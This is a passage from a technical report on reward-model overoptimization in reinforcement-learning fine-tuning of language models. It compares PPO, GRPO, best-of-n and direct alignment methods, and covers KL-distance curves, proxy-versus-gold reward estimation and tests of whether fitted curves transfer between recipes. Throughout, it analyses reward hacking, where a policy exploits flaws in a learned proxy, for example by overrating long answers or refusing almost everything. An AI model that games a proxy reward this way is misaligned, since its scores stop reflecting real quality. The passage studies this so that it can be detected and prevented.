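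The update for each prompt therefore has the same direction, and only the weighting of prompts differs. With the division, a prompt that the policy gets right 1% of the time receives 20% of the weight of a prompt it gets right half of the time. Without the division, it receives 4%. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions count for more than they otherwise would. Their analysis sets λ to zero, so no penalty is involved. But because all prompts share the model's parameters, changing their weights still changes what the model learns.

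A learned proxy makes this worse because it almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group whose answers all get the same reward has zero advantage and adds nothing to the policy gradient. With a reward model, a group whose scores differ by a few thousandths still produces advantages of normal size, and much of that difference may be error. DAPO's filter wouldn't catch such groups. (Lian found no benefit from the filter even on an arithmetic puzzle with automatic checks, and got the best results from DAPO with it switched off.) A simple safeguard would be to ignore groups whose scores have a standard deviation below a set minimum.

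### Dividing by answer length

GRPO also divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens, so the effective reward is (r − b)/length. Because b/length varies between answers, subtracting the baseline b can change the expected gradient.

With a baseline of 0.5, two wrong answers of 100 and 400 tokens, each with a reward of 0, have effective rewards of −0.005 and −0.00125, so training discourages the long answer less. Two right answers of the same lengths, each with a reward of 1, have effective rewards of 0.005 and 0.00125, so training favors the short one. Over time, wrong answers tend to become longer and right answers shorter.

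Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which drops both divisions. Under both algorithms, answers at first got longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, and on test questions wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two divisions, but the length formula directly predicts this pattern.

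An automatic checker decided the rewards, so the experiment could not measure overoptimization of a learned proxy. With a proxy that overrates long answers, a common flaw, GRPO's division by length would let below-average answers grow longer while holding back the long answers that the proxy scores highest. Length also affects the KL axis, because an answer's KL distance is summed over its tokens. If answers double in length and each token differs from the reference policy as much as before, KL distance doubles and d grows by 41%, whether or not quality has changed.

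### Entropy bonuses

Lian lists one more difference. PPO often includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, and GRPO doesn't. For a single choice among answers, an entropy bonus with weight c changes the solution to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(λ/(λ + c)) · exp(r(y)/(λ + c)).

The entropy bonus weakens the effect of the reward, as a larger λ would, and also flattens the reference policy. With λ = 0.05 and c = 0.01, the probability of an answer with a reference probability of one in a million rises by a factor of 6.8 relative to that of an answer with the same reward and a reference probability of 10%. This flattening increases the KL distance without raising the proxy reward. If the old PPO runs had an entropy bonus and the new runs don't, the curves should differ somewhat for this reason alone.

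### PPO and best-of-n

The best gold-reward evidence on changing the method is still Gao and colleagues' comparison of PPO with best-of-n. Gold reward took far more KL distance to rise, and to fall again, with PPO than with best-of-n.

Besides the drift mentioned earlier, Gao and colleagues point to a difference in where the methods search. Best-of-n only selects among answers that the reference policy already gives, while each PPO update builds on the previous one, so changes accumulate. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL distance. They conclude that KL distance works well for comparing runs of one method, but not for comparing the amount of optimization between methods.

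Gold reward also falls along a different curve after its peak. At f times the peak distance d*, it is R*·f(2 − f) under the best-of-n formula and R*·f(1 − log f) under the reinforcement learning formula.

| KL distance relative to the peak | Share of peak gold reward, best-of-n | Share of peak gold reward, reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

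Even a team that knows where gold reward peaks under a new method can't assume that overshooting the peak will reduce gold reward by the same amount as it did under the old one. Large overshoots are hard to reach with best-of-n, because each additional nat of KL divergence requires almost three times as many samples.

Best-of-n differs from PPO much more than GRPO does, because GRPO also updates the policy repeatedly in small gradient steps. Comparing PPO with best-of-n shows that the coefficients can depend on the method even when the proxy stays the same, but it doesn't measure how much they differ between two policy-gradient algorithms.

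### Distance from the best achievable curve

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO and best-of-n with the best achievable curve, which gives the highest expected reward any policy can reach at each KL distance. They estimated this curve by drawing 10,000 answers per prompt from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/λ), with λ between 0.01 and 10.

| | BeaverTails | Share of best achievable | TL;DR | Share of best achievable |
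| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best achievable | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |

The best PPO run on TL;DR is one of the two noisy runs mentioned earlier. The best of the other PPO runs gained 0.187, or 48% of the best achievable gain.

Best-of-n's strong performance is unsurprising. If rewards are normally distributed, the highest reward among 1,000 answers is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is 94% of the largest gain possible at the same KL distance (3.44). With only 4 answers, best-of-n still reaches 91% of the corresponding limit.

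The shortfall of PPO and GRPO is harder to explain. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would put it below the curve because the curve assumes the same λ for every prompt. But PPO normally doesn't do this, and it fell just as far short on BeaverTails and further short on TL;DR. The main cause is more likely something the two algorithms share, such as gradient noise or drift unrelated to the reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. However, each algorithm had at most 15 runs per task, so better settings might still close part of the gap.

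PPO and GRPO differ by 0.033 on BeaverTails, much less than the gap of about 0.2 between two GRPO runs with identical listed settings. GRPO's lead on TL;DR is too large to attribute to that kind of variation between runs, but the PPO runs also used different learning rates and mostly smaller batches. The sweep is therefore weak evidence for a difference between the algorithms themselves.

All of these gains are in the reward that the runs were optimizing. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n gains more proxy reward per nat than PPO does, and that its gold reward peaks at a smaller KL distance. If the team switches to a more efficient algorithm, a stopping point in nats from the old algorithm's curve may therefore come too late.

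Suppose a new algorithm produces policies with the same proxy and gold rewards as the old one, but at half the KL distance. A curve with α = 1.0 and β = 0.40 becomes one with α = 1.22 and β = 0.57. The peak moves from 20 to 10 nats and keeps its height. A team that compared only β would see it rise by 41% and conclude that the new algorithm overoptimizes more, although both algorithms reach the same peak gold reward. If the team still stopped at 20 nats, it would lose about 8% of the peak gold reward. If the new algorithm needed only a quarter of the old KL distance, the team would lose 39%.

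### Direct alignment methods

Direct alignment methods such as DPO are an extreme case of off-policy training, because in their standard form they never sample from the policy they are training. DPO starts from the same penalized objective as PPO and rewrites the reward in terms of the policy that maximizes that objective. In theory, both methods therefore have the same optimal policy for the same reward.

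*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares three of these methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC. All three compute how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the reference policy, and subtract the same quantity for the rejected answer. They multiply the result by λ to get a margin m, and differ only in the loss they apply to it.

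| Method | Loss | Effect of a margin above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | −log σ(m) | The loss keeps falling, so training keeps widening the margin |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | The loss is zero, so training stops pushing |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | The loss rises, so training narrows the margin again |

The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, and tried seven values of λ for each method. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat the ones in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew. With the weaker penalties, it peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data.

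DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO seemed less prone to overoptimization, and its loss is the only one of the three that penalizes margins that are too large. But IPO also generally ended at a smaller KL distance for the same λ, which leaves less room for overoptimization, so part of its advantage may come from stopping earlier on a similar curve. Separating these two explanations requires comparing win rates at equal KL distance.

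Model size had a strong effect. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much larger KL distances than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost at once, while the largest model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. By contrast, in the PPO experiments of Gao and colleagues, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance. The results may differ because a directly trained model also serves as the proxy, so a smaller model is also a weaker proxy.

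Adding a length penalty changed the curve. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised length-corrected win rates, but at small KL distances the model did worse than with the standard objective. Overoptimization persisted and may have worsened.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates better than a quadratic in KL distance, but a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The data therefore don't distinguish the two formulas, and the reinforcement learning formula's good fit is no evidence that direct alignment methods follow the same kind of curve as PPO. The fitted coefficients also don't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because these methods have no separate proxy that an experimenter could hold fixed.

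### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have fitted α and β for PPO, GRPO and a REINFORCE variant such as RLOO against the same proxy and gold reward models. Until one does, any forecast of a new policy-gradient algorithm's reward curves relies mainly on the algebra of its update.

The old PPO curve is a better guide to RLOO than to GRPO. With the KL penalty in the reward, RLOO has the same solution as PPO if PPO's value function is accurate and neither algorithm uses an entropy bonus or divides by length. They still differ in noise, clipping and sample reuse, which change the path to that solution. Standard GRPO also changes the objective, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and by response length, and uses a different form of KL penalty. To use its old curve without training a value function, the team can choose RLOO, or Dr. GRPO with the KL penalty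 moved into the reward. With one update per batch, this form of Dr. GRPO is the same as RLOO up to a constant factor.

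## Measures that do not depend on the recipe

The team wants a measure that does not depend on the recipe. The team could replace KL distance with another horizontal axis, on which curves from different recipes might coincide, or compute a limit that holds for every recipe.

### Gold reward against proxy reward

Proxy reward is the obvious replacement for KL distance, since every algorithm maximizes it. In the toy model of gradient noise, a smaller batch increased KL distance but did not change proxy or gold reward at a given amount of progress. In that model, the curve of gold reward against proxy reward is therefore the same for every learning rate and batch size.

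On these axes, the PPO and best-of-n curves of Gao and colleagues look much more alike, but PPO at first needs a larger increase in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward later peaks higher. Predicting PPO's gold reward from a best-of-n curve would therefore overestimate its early gains and underestimate its peak.

Best-of-n selects answers by proxy score alone. Let g(r) be the average gold reward of the reference policy's answers with proxy score r. The gold reward after selection is then the average of g over the selected scores, and the same holds for the exact solution of the penalized problem. If g is a straight line, average gold reward depends only on average proxy reward, so both methods give the same plot. For a normally distributed gold reward with independent normal noise, Gao and colleagues prove that g is a line with slope

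Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If g is nonlinear, a policy's average gold reward depends on the spread of its proxy scores as well as their average. Suppose g is 0, 1 and 0.5 at proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2. A policy whose answers all score 1 has a gold reward of 1, while a policy that splits evenly between scores of 0 and 2 has the same average proxy reward but a gold reward of 0.25. Reinforcement learning can also change which answers the policy gives at a particular score, so gold reward can differ even between policies with the same distribution of proxy scores.

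GRPO's division by the standard deviation shows how much the new axis might help. In the earlier two-prompt example, the division reduced the gold gain by 27% at equal KL distance, but by only about 6% at equal proxy gain.

The KL penalty has the opposite effect. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it raised proxy reward but not gold reward at a given KL distance, so the gold curves with and without the penalty overlap when plotted against KL distance but separate when plotted against proxy reward. For example, suppose the gold curve has α = 1.0 and β = 0.40, and proxy reward is 1.5d without a penalty and 1.8d with one. At a proxy gain of 3, the gold gain is 1.45 without the penalty and 1.33 with it. At a proxy gain of 12, it is 1.35 without and 1.61 with. Both runs peak at the same gold reward, but at a proxy gain of 6.7 without the penalty and 8.1 with it.

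Neither axis therefore works for every change of recipe. Proxy reward is the better axis if the new setting mainly changes how much KL distance the run covers without gaining reward. KL distance is better if the new setting raises proxy reward without raising gold reward. A switch from PPO to GRPO could do both.

In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) suggest a third axis to replace KL distance, the average margin by which the policy prefers the better answer in its training pairs. They tested it only for methods that train directly on preference pairs.

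Even with a fixed proxy, the outcome depends on which policies a method can reach. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a small, exactly solvable model in which one optimizer can move probability to any output and the other can choose only from a restricted family of policies. The model has two proxies with the same largest error, 0.9. The first proxy overrates rare, bad outputs. On this proxy, the unrestricted optimizer raises true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40 under stronger optimization, while the restricted optimizer ends at 0.60. The second proxy makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and the restricted optimizer reaches a policy with a proxy reward of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

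### The best achievable curve

The best achievable curve is the same for every recipe. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for it from the reweighted policy π*, the solution of the penalized problem. Solving the reweighting formula for the reward gives

r = λ log(π*/π_ref) + λ log Z.

The average of the right side over answers from π* is λ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + λ log Z. Over answers from the reference policy it is −λ KL(π_ref ‖ π*) + λ log Z. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

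gain = λ [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the Gaussian example at λ = 0.5, both KL terms are 4 nats, so the proxy gain is 0.5 × 8 = 4, as in the earlier table.

Reward does grow with the square root of KL distance in some cases, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues go too far when they say that this result disproves that older belief. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the two KL terms are equal and the formula reduces to σ√(2K), where K is the KL distance. Other well-behaved rewards also follow the square root close to the reference policy and depart from it only further out.

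The Jeffreys formula requires π*, which nobody has before training, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues rewrite the gain. Let w = exp(r/λ)/Z, the factor by which π* changes an answer's probability. The average of w over the reference policy's answers is 1. For any reward r′, including one that training never used, the average under π* equals the reference policy's average of w·r′. The gain is therefore

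E[w·r′] − E[w]·E[r′] = Cov(r′, w),

with all averages over answers from the reference policy.

### Estimating the curve without training

The covariance form leads to a simple procedure:

1. Draw n answers to each prompt from the reference policy and score them.
2. Choose a λ and give each answer the weight exp(r/λ), where r is its proxy reward.
3. Estimate the gain as the weighted average reward minus the plain average.
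4. Estimate the KL distance as the weighted average proxy reward divided by λ, minus the logarithm of the average weight.
5. Average both estimates over the prompts, then repeat with other values of λ.

For a gold curve, step 3 uses gold rewards while the weights still come from the proxy. (Monteiro Paes and colleagues attach the labels "gold" and "proxy" the other way round in their definition of the estimator, which would predict the proxy reward of a policy trained on gold.) Suppose four sampled answers have proxy rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2 and gold rewards of 0, 0, 2 and 1:

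| λ | KL distance (nats) | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 0.27 |

The gold gain rises and falls, and the team has seen this without training a policy.

The number of answers per prompt, n, limits how far the curve extends. Even with all the weight on one answer, the estimated KL distance is at most log n, or 1.39 nats for 4 answers and 9.21 for 10,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that 10 or 100 answers per prompt gave a curve that was too low and ended too early, while 1,000 gave nearly the same curve as 10,000 over most of the range.

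Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that this kind of reweighting requires about exp(K) samples in a fairly general setting. That is about 150 answers per prompt at 5 nats, 1,100 at 7 nats and 485 million at 20 nats, where the example PPO curve peaks. The method can therefore describe the region near the reference policy, but many reinforcement learning runs move much further from it.

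This also affects the published comparison. The best achievable curve for BeaverTails ends at 9.14 nats, just below the maximum of 9.21 for 10,000 answers. At that point nearly all the weight is on each prompt's highest-scoring answer, which best-of-10,000 would also pick, so the two methods had to agree closely. If rewards were normally distributed, the highest of 10,000 would average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, while the true limit at 9.14 nats would be 4.28. The estimated limit could therefore be about 10% too low at the end of the curve, and the shortfall of PPO and GRPO somewhat larger than it appeared.

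### Predicting gold reward near the reference policy

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested their estimator with only the proxy as the measure of success. Aouad and colleagues made the corresponding calculation with a separate gold model. They reweighted 8,192 answers per prompt by their proxy scores and averaged the gold scores.

With human raters instead of a gold model, scoring that many answers would cost too much. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) addresses this problem for small KL distances. One option it describes is to estimate the average human rating at each proxy score, the function g from above, and then average g over the reweighted scores. This requires far fewer ratings because each rating also helps estimate g at similar scores.

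The team can't replace these gold scores with the proxy's validation loss. Suppose the preference data compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that adding any constant to the scores of all refusals would then leave the loss unchanged, because it cancels in every comparison. But the policy chooses between helping and refusing, so a large enough constant would make it refuse almost everything.

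Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive a formula for the gold reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the gold reward. The loss depends on the exponential of the proxy's error divided by λ, which they say explains why weak penalties lead to reward hacking. But the formula compares the two optimized policies at the same λ, not at the same KL distance. In the Gaussian example, both policies gain 1/λ in gold reward, so the formula gives a loss of zero even though half of the proxy's variance is noise. The noise increases the KL distance of the policy optimized for the proxy. At equal KL distance, that policy gains 29% less gold reward than the one optimized for the gold reward.

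A drop in the estimated gold curve is a warning about the proxy, but it doesn't prove that gold reward will keep falling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that true reward changes direction at most once when a single parameter controls the strength of optimization. This can't hold for every proxy, because if g rises, falls and rises again, gold reward under reweighting can do the same.

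### Why the limit does not locate a run

Knowing the best achievable curve doesn't tell the team where its own run will be. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) contains an identity that shows what is missing. The penalized objective of any policy π falls short of its maximum by exactly

λ KL(π ‖ π*).

If π has the same KL distance from the reference policy as π*, this is also its shortfall in proxy reward. To predict the shortfall, the team would have to know how far its trained policy will be from π*, and that depends on the recipe.

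Knowing how far a policy's proxy gain falls short of the best achievable at its KL distance does not determine its gold reward. Suppose answers vary in true quality, in the proxy's error and in some irrelevant feature, all independent and normally distributed with variance 1. A policy that shifts the three averages by a, b and c has a KL distance of (a² + b² + c²)/2, a proxy gain of a + b and a gold gain of a. At 4 nats, the best achievable proxy gain is 4, with a = b = 2 and c = 0.

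A run with a proxy gain of only 3 at the same distance has a gold gain of 1.5 if it has drifted along the irrelevant feature and otherwise treated quality and error alike. The gold gain could be as low as 0.18 if errors are easier to learn than quality, or as high as 2.82 if quality is easier. In the last case, the run has more gold reward than the policy with the best possible proxy reward, so the curve is an upper bound on proxy reward but not on the gold reward of a policy trained on that proxy.

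Scaling the curve down by a fixed percentage doesn't solve this problem, because how far PPO and GRPO fell short depended on the algorithm and task, and no one measured the gold reward of those runs.

### A limit from the amount of preference data

Aouad and colleagues derive a different limit, on the gold reward itself. In their model, possible answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The policy learns about the rewards only from M comparisons, and it has a KL budget of K nats. However it uses the comparisons, its gold gain is at most

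σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain twice. For the KL part, let R be the chosen answer's gold reward minus the mean. A standard inequality says that, for any t > 0, the policy's average of tR is at most K plus the logarithm of the reference policy's average of exp(tR). The reference policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

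gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, makes the right side σ√(2K).

For the data part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The policy has no information about any other answer, so choosing one brings no gain on average. About 2pM of the compared answers suit the prompt, and the highest of N normal rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. This gives the second bound. The extra 1 in the logarithm allows for a choice that brings no gain.

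Neither half of the proof depends on the training algorithm, so within the model the bound holds for PPO, GRPO and any other algorithm. Aouad and colleagues also show that, with suitable comparisons and a suitable reference policy, optimizing a proxy can produce gains that grow at the same rate as the bound. They suggest increasing the KL budget in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

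The model is very simplified. It assumes that comparisons teach the policy nothing about answers outside the dataset, while real reward models are useful because they generalize to new answers. The parameter p represents this generalization, which the team can't measure directly. The bound also only levels off at large K and has no counterpart to β, so it can't predict how much gold reward a run loses after its peak.

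### What the experiments tested

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of three sizes with 300 comparisons per prompt, and increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They recorded the highest gold gain each proxy reached across optimization strengths, and fitted a + b√(log M) to these gains. R² ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimization method.

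This is good evidence that more comparisons bring slowly diminishing returns. If the gain were proportional to √(log M), doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would increase it by only 2.7%. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because log M without the root fitted slightly better for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noisy labels, although tests with noiseless labels favored the square root for the two larger proxies. Every added comparison also came with new prompts, so the experiments can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

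Reward models may also need a minimum amount of data before the law applies. Gao and colleagues found that proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though some of their other internal results contradicted part of this pattern.

The law describes how the budget should grow with M, but its constants have to come from elsewhere, so log M itself isn't a reliable stopping point in nats. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of all sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons, but β still changed with proxy size, which moved the peak. The best-of-n experiments of Aouad and colleagues reached only 8 nats, so they couldn't test a budget of log M nats on most of their datasets. For any dataset with more than about 3,000 comparisons, log M is greater than 8.

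Aouad and colleagues describe the law as robust to the optimization algorithm, but they tested only best-of-n and reweighting. Both methods reuse answers from the reference policy and favor those with high proxy scores, so their agreement isn't surprising. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, and they leave policy training to future work. The upper bound should still apply to reinforcement learning if the model's assumptions hold, but there is no evidence that PPO or GRPO runs follow the fitted curve.

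*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies a similar model and proves that, however little information about the true reward is available, some proxy improves on the status quo if optimization is weak enough. This supports stopping early but doesn't determine when to stop.

### Using these measures before a change of recipe

| Measure | What the team needs | What it can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
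| Gold against proxy reward | Both scores for the old runs, and for early checkpoints of the new one | Whether the new recipe gets as much gold reward from each unit of proxy reward |
| Reweighted reference samples | About 1,000 scored answers per prompt | The gold curve of the exact solutions up to about 7 nats, and the highest possible proxy reward |
| √min{log M, K} | The number of comparisons | Roughly how much more data could help |

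The reference samples are the best place to start, because the team can score them before it chooses a recipe. If the estimated gold reward starts to fall less than 7 nats from the reference policy, the proxy has a flaw that any recipe that optimizes it well is likely to exploit. The team should then fix the proxy before it compares algorithms. If gold reward keeps rising over that range, the proxy may still fail at larger distances, and the new run may go much further than 7 nats.

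The plot of gold against proxy reward becomes useful once the new run has a few checkpoints. The team should use raw proxy scores on the same held-out prompts for both recipes, because the reward in a training log may include the KL penalty or GRPO's standardization. Both recipes also need the same proxy, since scores from two reward models have no common scale. If λ changes, the team should also compare gold reward at equal KL distance.

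## Testing whether a curve transfers to another recipe or a frontier run

To find out whether its PPO curve holds for the new recipe, the team has to use the curve to predict the gold reward of runs with that recipe, then measure the actual gold reward. It can do this with small models before the large run starts. Even if the curve predicts the small runs correctly, it may fail at a larger scale. The closest evidence about larger scales comes from large runs that measured task performance instead of gold reward.

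### A transfer test

1. Keep the proxy, gold model, prompts and reference policy fixed, and estimate KL distance in the same way throughout.
2. Fit α and β to runs with the old recipe that continue past the peak.
3. Write down the predicted gold reward at several KL distances, the predicted peak and the largest acceptable error.
4. Run the new recipe with several seeds, and let these runs continue past the predicted peak too.
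5. Compare the prediction errors with the variation between seeds.
6. Refit both sets of runs together, with a shared α, a shared β or neither.

The third step has to come before the new runs, because afterwards it is easy to justify dropping a seed that doesn't fit or a few early checkpoints. The fifth step needs a control, because the old curve will have some error even on new seeds of the old recipe. To measure that error, the team can fit the curve to half of the old seeds and predict the other half. If the errors on the new recipe are about as large as those on the held-out seeds, they are not evidence against transfer.

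Finding no significant difference between two recipes' curves is not necessarily evidence that the curve transfers, since a noisy test can miss a large difference. Suppose a team would accept an error of 0.1 in gold reward and has eight seeds per recipe, and gold reward at a given KL distance has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds. The 90% confidence interval for the difference between the recipes then extends about 0.09 to either side of the measured value. The team could conclude that the recipes agree to within 0.1 only if the measured difference was about 0.01 or less.

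### A worked example

Suppose the old recipe has α = 1.0 and β = 0.40, as in the earlier examples, and the new recipe has the same α but β = 0.50. The peak formula gives a maximum gold reward of 1.79 at 20.1 nats for the old recipe and 1.36 at 7.4 nats for the new one.

| KL distance (nats) | Gold reward, old recipe | Gold reward, new recipe | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
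| 4 | 1.45 | 1.31 | 0.14 |
| 7.4 | 1.63 | 1.36 | 0.27 |
| 20.1 | 1.79 | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 1.38 |

If the team stops the new run at the old recipe's peak, it gets a gold reward of 1.12 instead of the expected 1.79. Most of that shortfall was unavoidable, because the new recipe never exceeds 1.36. The wrong stopping point accounts for the other 0.24, which is 18% of the new recipe's maximum. The opposite mistake, stopping the old recipe at the new one's peak, would give 1.63, which is 9% below the old recipe's maximum.

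When only β differs, the gap between the curves is the difference in β times d log d. The gap is zero at 1 nat and grows quickly after that, so a test that stops early is unlikely to detect it. The next table shows how many seeds per recipe a standard t-test needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level.

| Standard deviation between seeds | Seeds needed at 4 nats | Seeds needed at 20.1 nats |
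| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 34 | 3 |

With four seeds per recipe and a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the two averages at 4 nats has a standard error of 0.14, as large as the true difference. Seeds may diverge more at larger distances, which would raise the numbers in the last column, but the gap at 20 nats is almost five times the gap at 4 nats. Small runs that go well past the peak are therefore a better use of compute than many short ones.

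The large run will probably have only one seed, but the team can compare its checkpoints with the prediction. In the example, if the standard deviation is 0.1, the new recipe's gold reward falls two standard deviations below the old curve at about 5.5 nats, before it peaks. If the standard deviation is 0.2, this happens at about 11 nats, where the new recipe still has 98% of its best gold reward. So a wrong prediction does little damage if the team measures gold reward during the run and is prepared to stop.

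### Refitting the two recipes together

The joint fits help explain why a prediction failed. In the example, a fit with one α and two values of β will describe the data well, since the curves agree at 1 nat and separate later. If only α differs, the curves differ from the start. With α at 0.9 and β unchanged at 0.40, gold reward is 0.1 lower at 1 nat, and the peak moves from 20 to 12 nats.

If both coefficients differ, the team should try one more fit before discarding the old curve. The new recipe may produce the same policies as the old one but at different KL distances, like the more efficient algorithm in the earlier example. Its gold reward at distance d would then equal the old recipe's at c·d for some constant c. The team only has to fit c, and if the fit is good, it can keep using the old curve with a rescaled KL axis. This fit would fail for the two recipes here because their peaks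 have different heights, and rescaling the axis doesn't change a peak's height.

To choose between these fits, the team can leave out one seed at a time and use the simplest fit that predicts the left-out seeds about as well as the other fits do.

Short runs can't establish that two recipes have the same α, but assuming they do can make a difference in β look well established. If each recipe has the seven checkpoints between 1 and 4 nats from the earlier error calculation, sharing α cuts the standard error of the difference in β from 0.088 to 0.031. The true difference of 0.10 is then about three standard errors instead of about one.

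### A large test within one recipe

The largest public test of this kind of prediction used a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems. They measured the pass rate, the share of sampled answers that an automatic checker accepts, on 1,000 held-out problems. They then fitted it with

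R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the number of GPU-hours and R₀ is the pass rate before training. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues also fitted their longest run with a power law, the usual form for pretraining, using data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours. The power law's ceiling was a pass rate of 1.0, while the sigmoid's was 0.645, close to where the run leveled off. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74 and the sigmoid's didn't change.

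*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* combines the settings that worked best into a recipe called ScaleRL. It tests the recipe's predictability by fitting a curve to the early part of a run and then continuing the run. The extended runs stayed close to the predicted curves. The last two columns below are calculated from the published coefficients and the formula.

| Run | GPU-hours used for the fit | GPU-hours at the end | Share of total gain at the end of the fit | Share at the end of the run |
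| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters, batch size 768 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters, batch size 2,048 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

Each of these tests began after the run had made about nine tenths of its eventual gain. They show that the runs stayed stable and leveled off where the fits predicted, which is valuable to anyone paying for 100,000 GPU-hours. But they are a weaker test of prediction than the doubling of compute suggests. A team has to predict a peak in gold reward while the curve is still rising, and a sigmoid can't represent a peak.

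The predictions also worked only for stable recipes. Khatri and colleagues' version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers hit the length limit. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits the same sigmoid to other math runs and holds out 29% of the points on average. For unstable runs that the curve doesn't fit, it uses the best performance before the collapse as the ceiling, which is a sensible way to describe a finished run but doesn't help predict one.

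### Which settings changed the ceiling

ScaleRL's ceiling and steepness roughly correspond to what the team wants to know about its own curve. A setting that changes only B or C_mid affects how fast the run improves, while one that changes A affects the performance it can eventually reach.

To judge whether two ceilings differ, Khatri and colleagues trained three runs with the same recipe. The fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, so they used 0.02 as their margin of error. When two recipes had ceilings within that margin, they refitted both with the average ceiling and compared only the steepness. This is the same idea as refitting two proxy–gold curves with a shared α, and they did it only after checking whether the ceilings differed.

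Several changes moved the ceiling by more than the margin:

- Computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in the starting recipe. The programs that generate answers and the programs that train on them give slightly different token probabilities, and the higher precision reduces the mismatch.
- Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO raised it by a large margin. CISPO caps the weight of a token whose probability has changed a lot but keeps its gradient, whereas PPO-style clipping removes the gradient. GSPO computes one probability ratio for the whole answer.
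- DAPO's upper clipping limit changed it in both directions. Raising the limit helped up to a point and then hurt.
- A larger batch (2,048 instead of 768) and a longer limit on answers (about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) each raised it from 0.610 to 0.645.

Other settings mainly changed efficiency. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, or not at all gave similar results, and a penalty on long answers did no better than cutting them off. Sampling 8, 16, 24 or 32 answers per problem, with the total batch size fixed, gave ceilings between 0.585 and 0.610, with no clear trend.

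The finding about standard deviations comes from right-or-wrong rewards, so it doesn't remove the risk that GRPO's division poses with a learned proxy.

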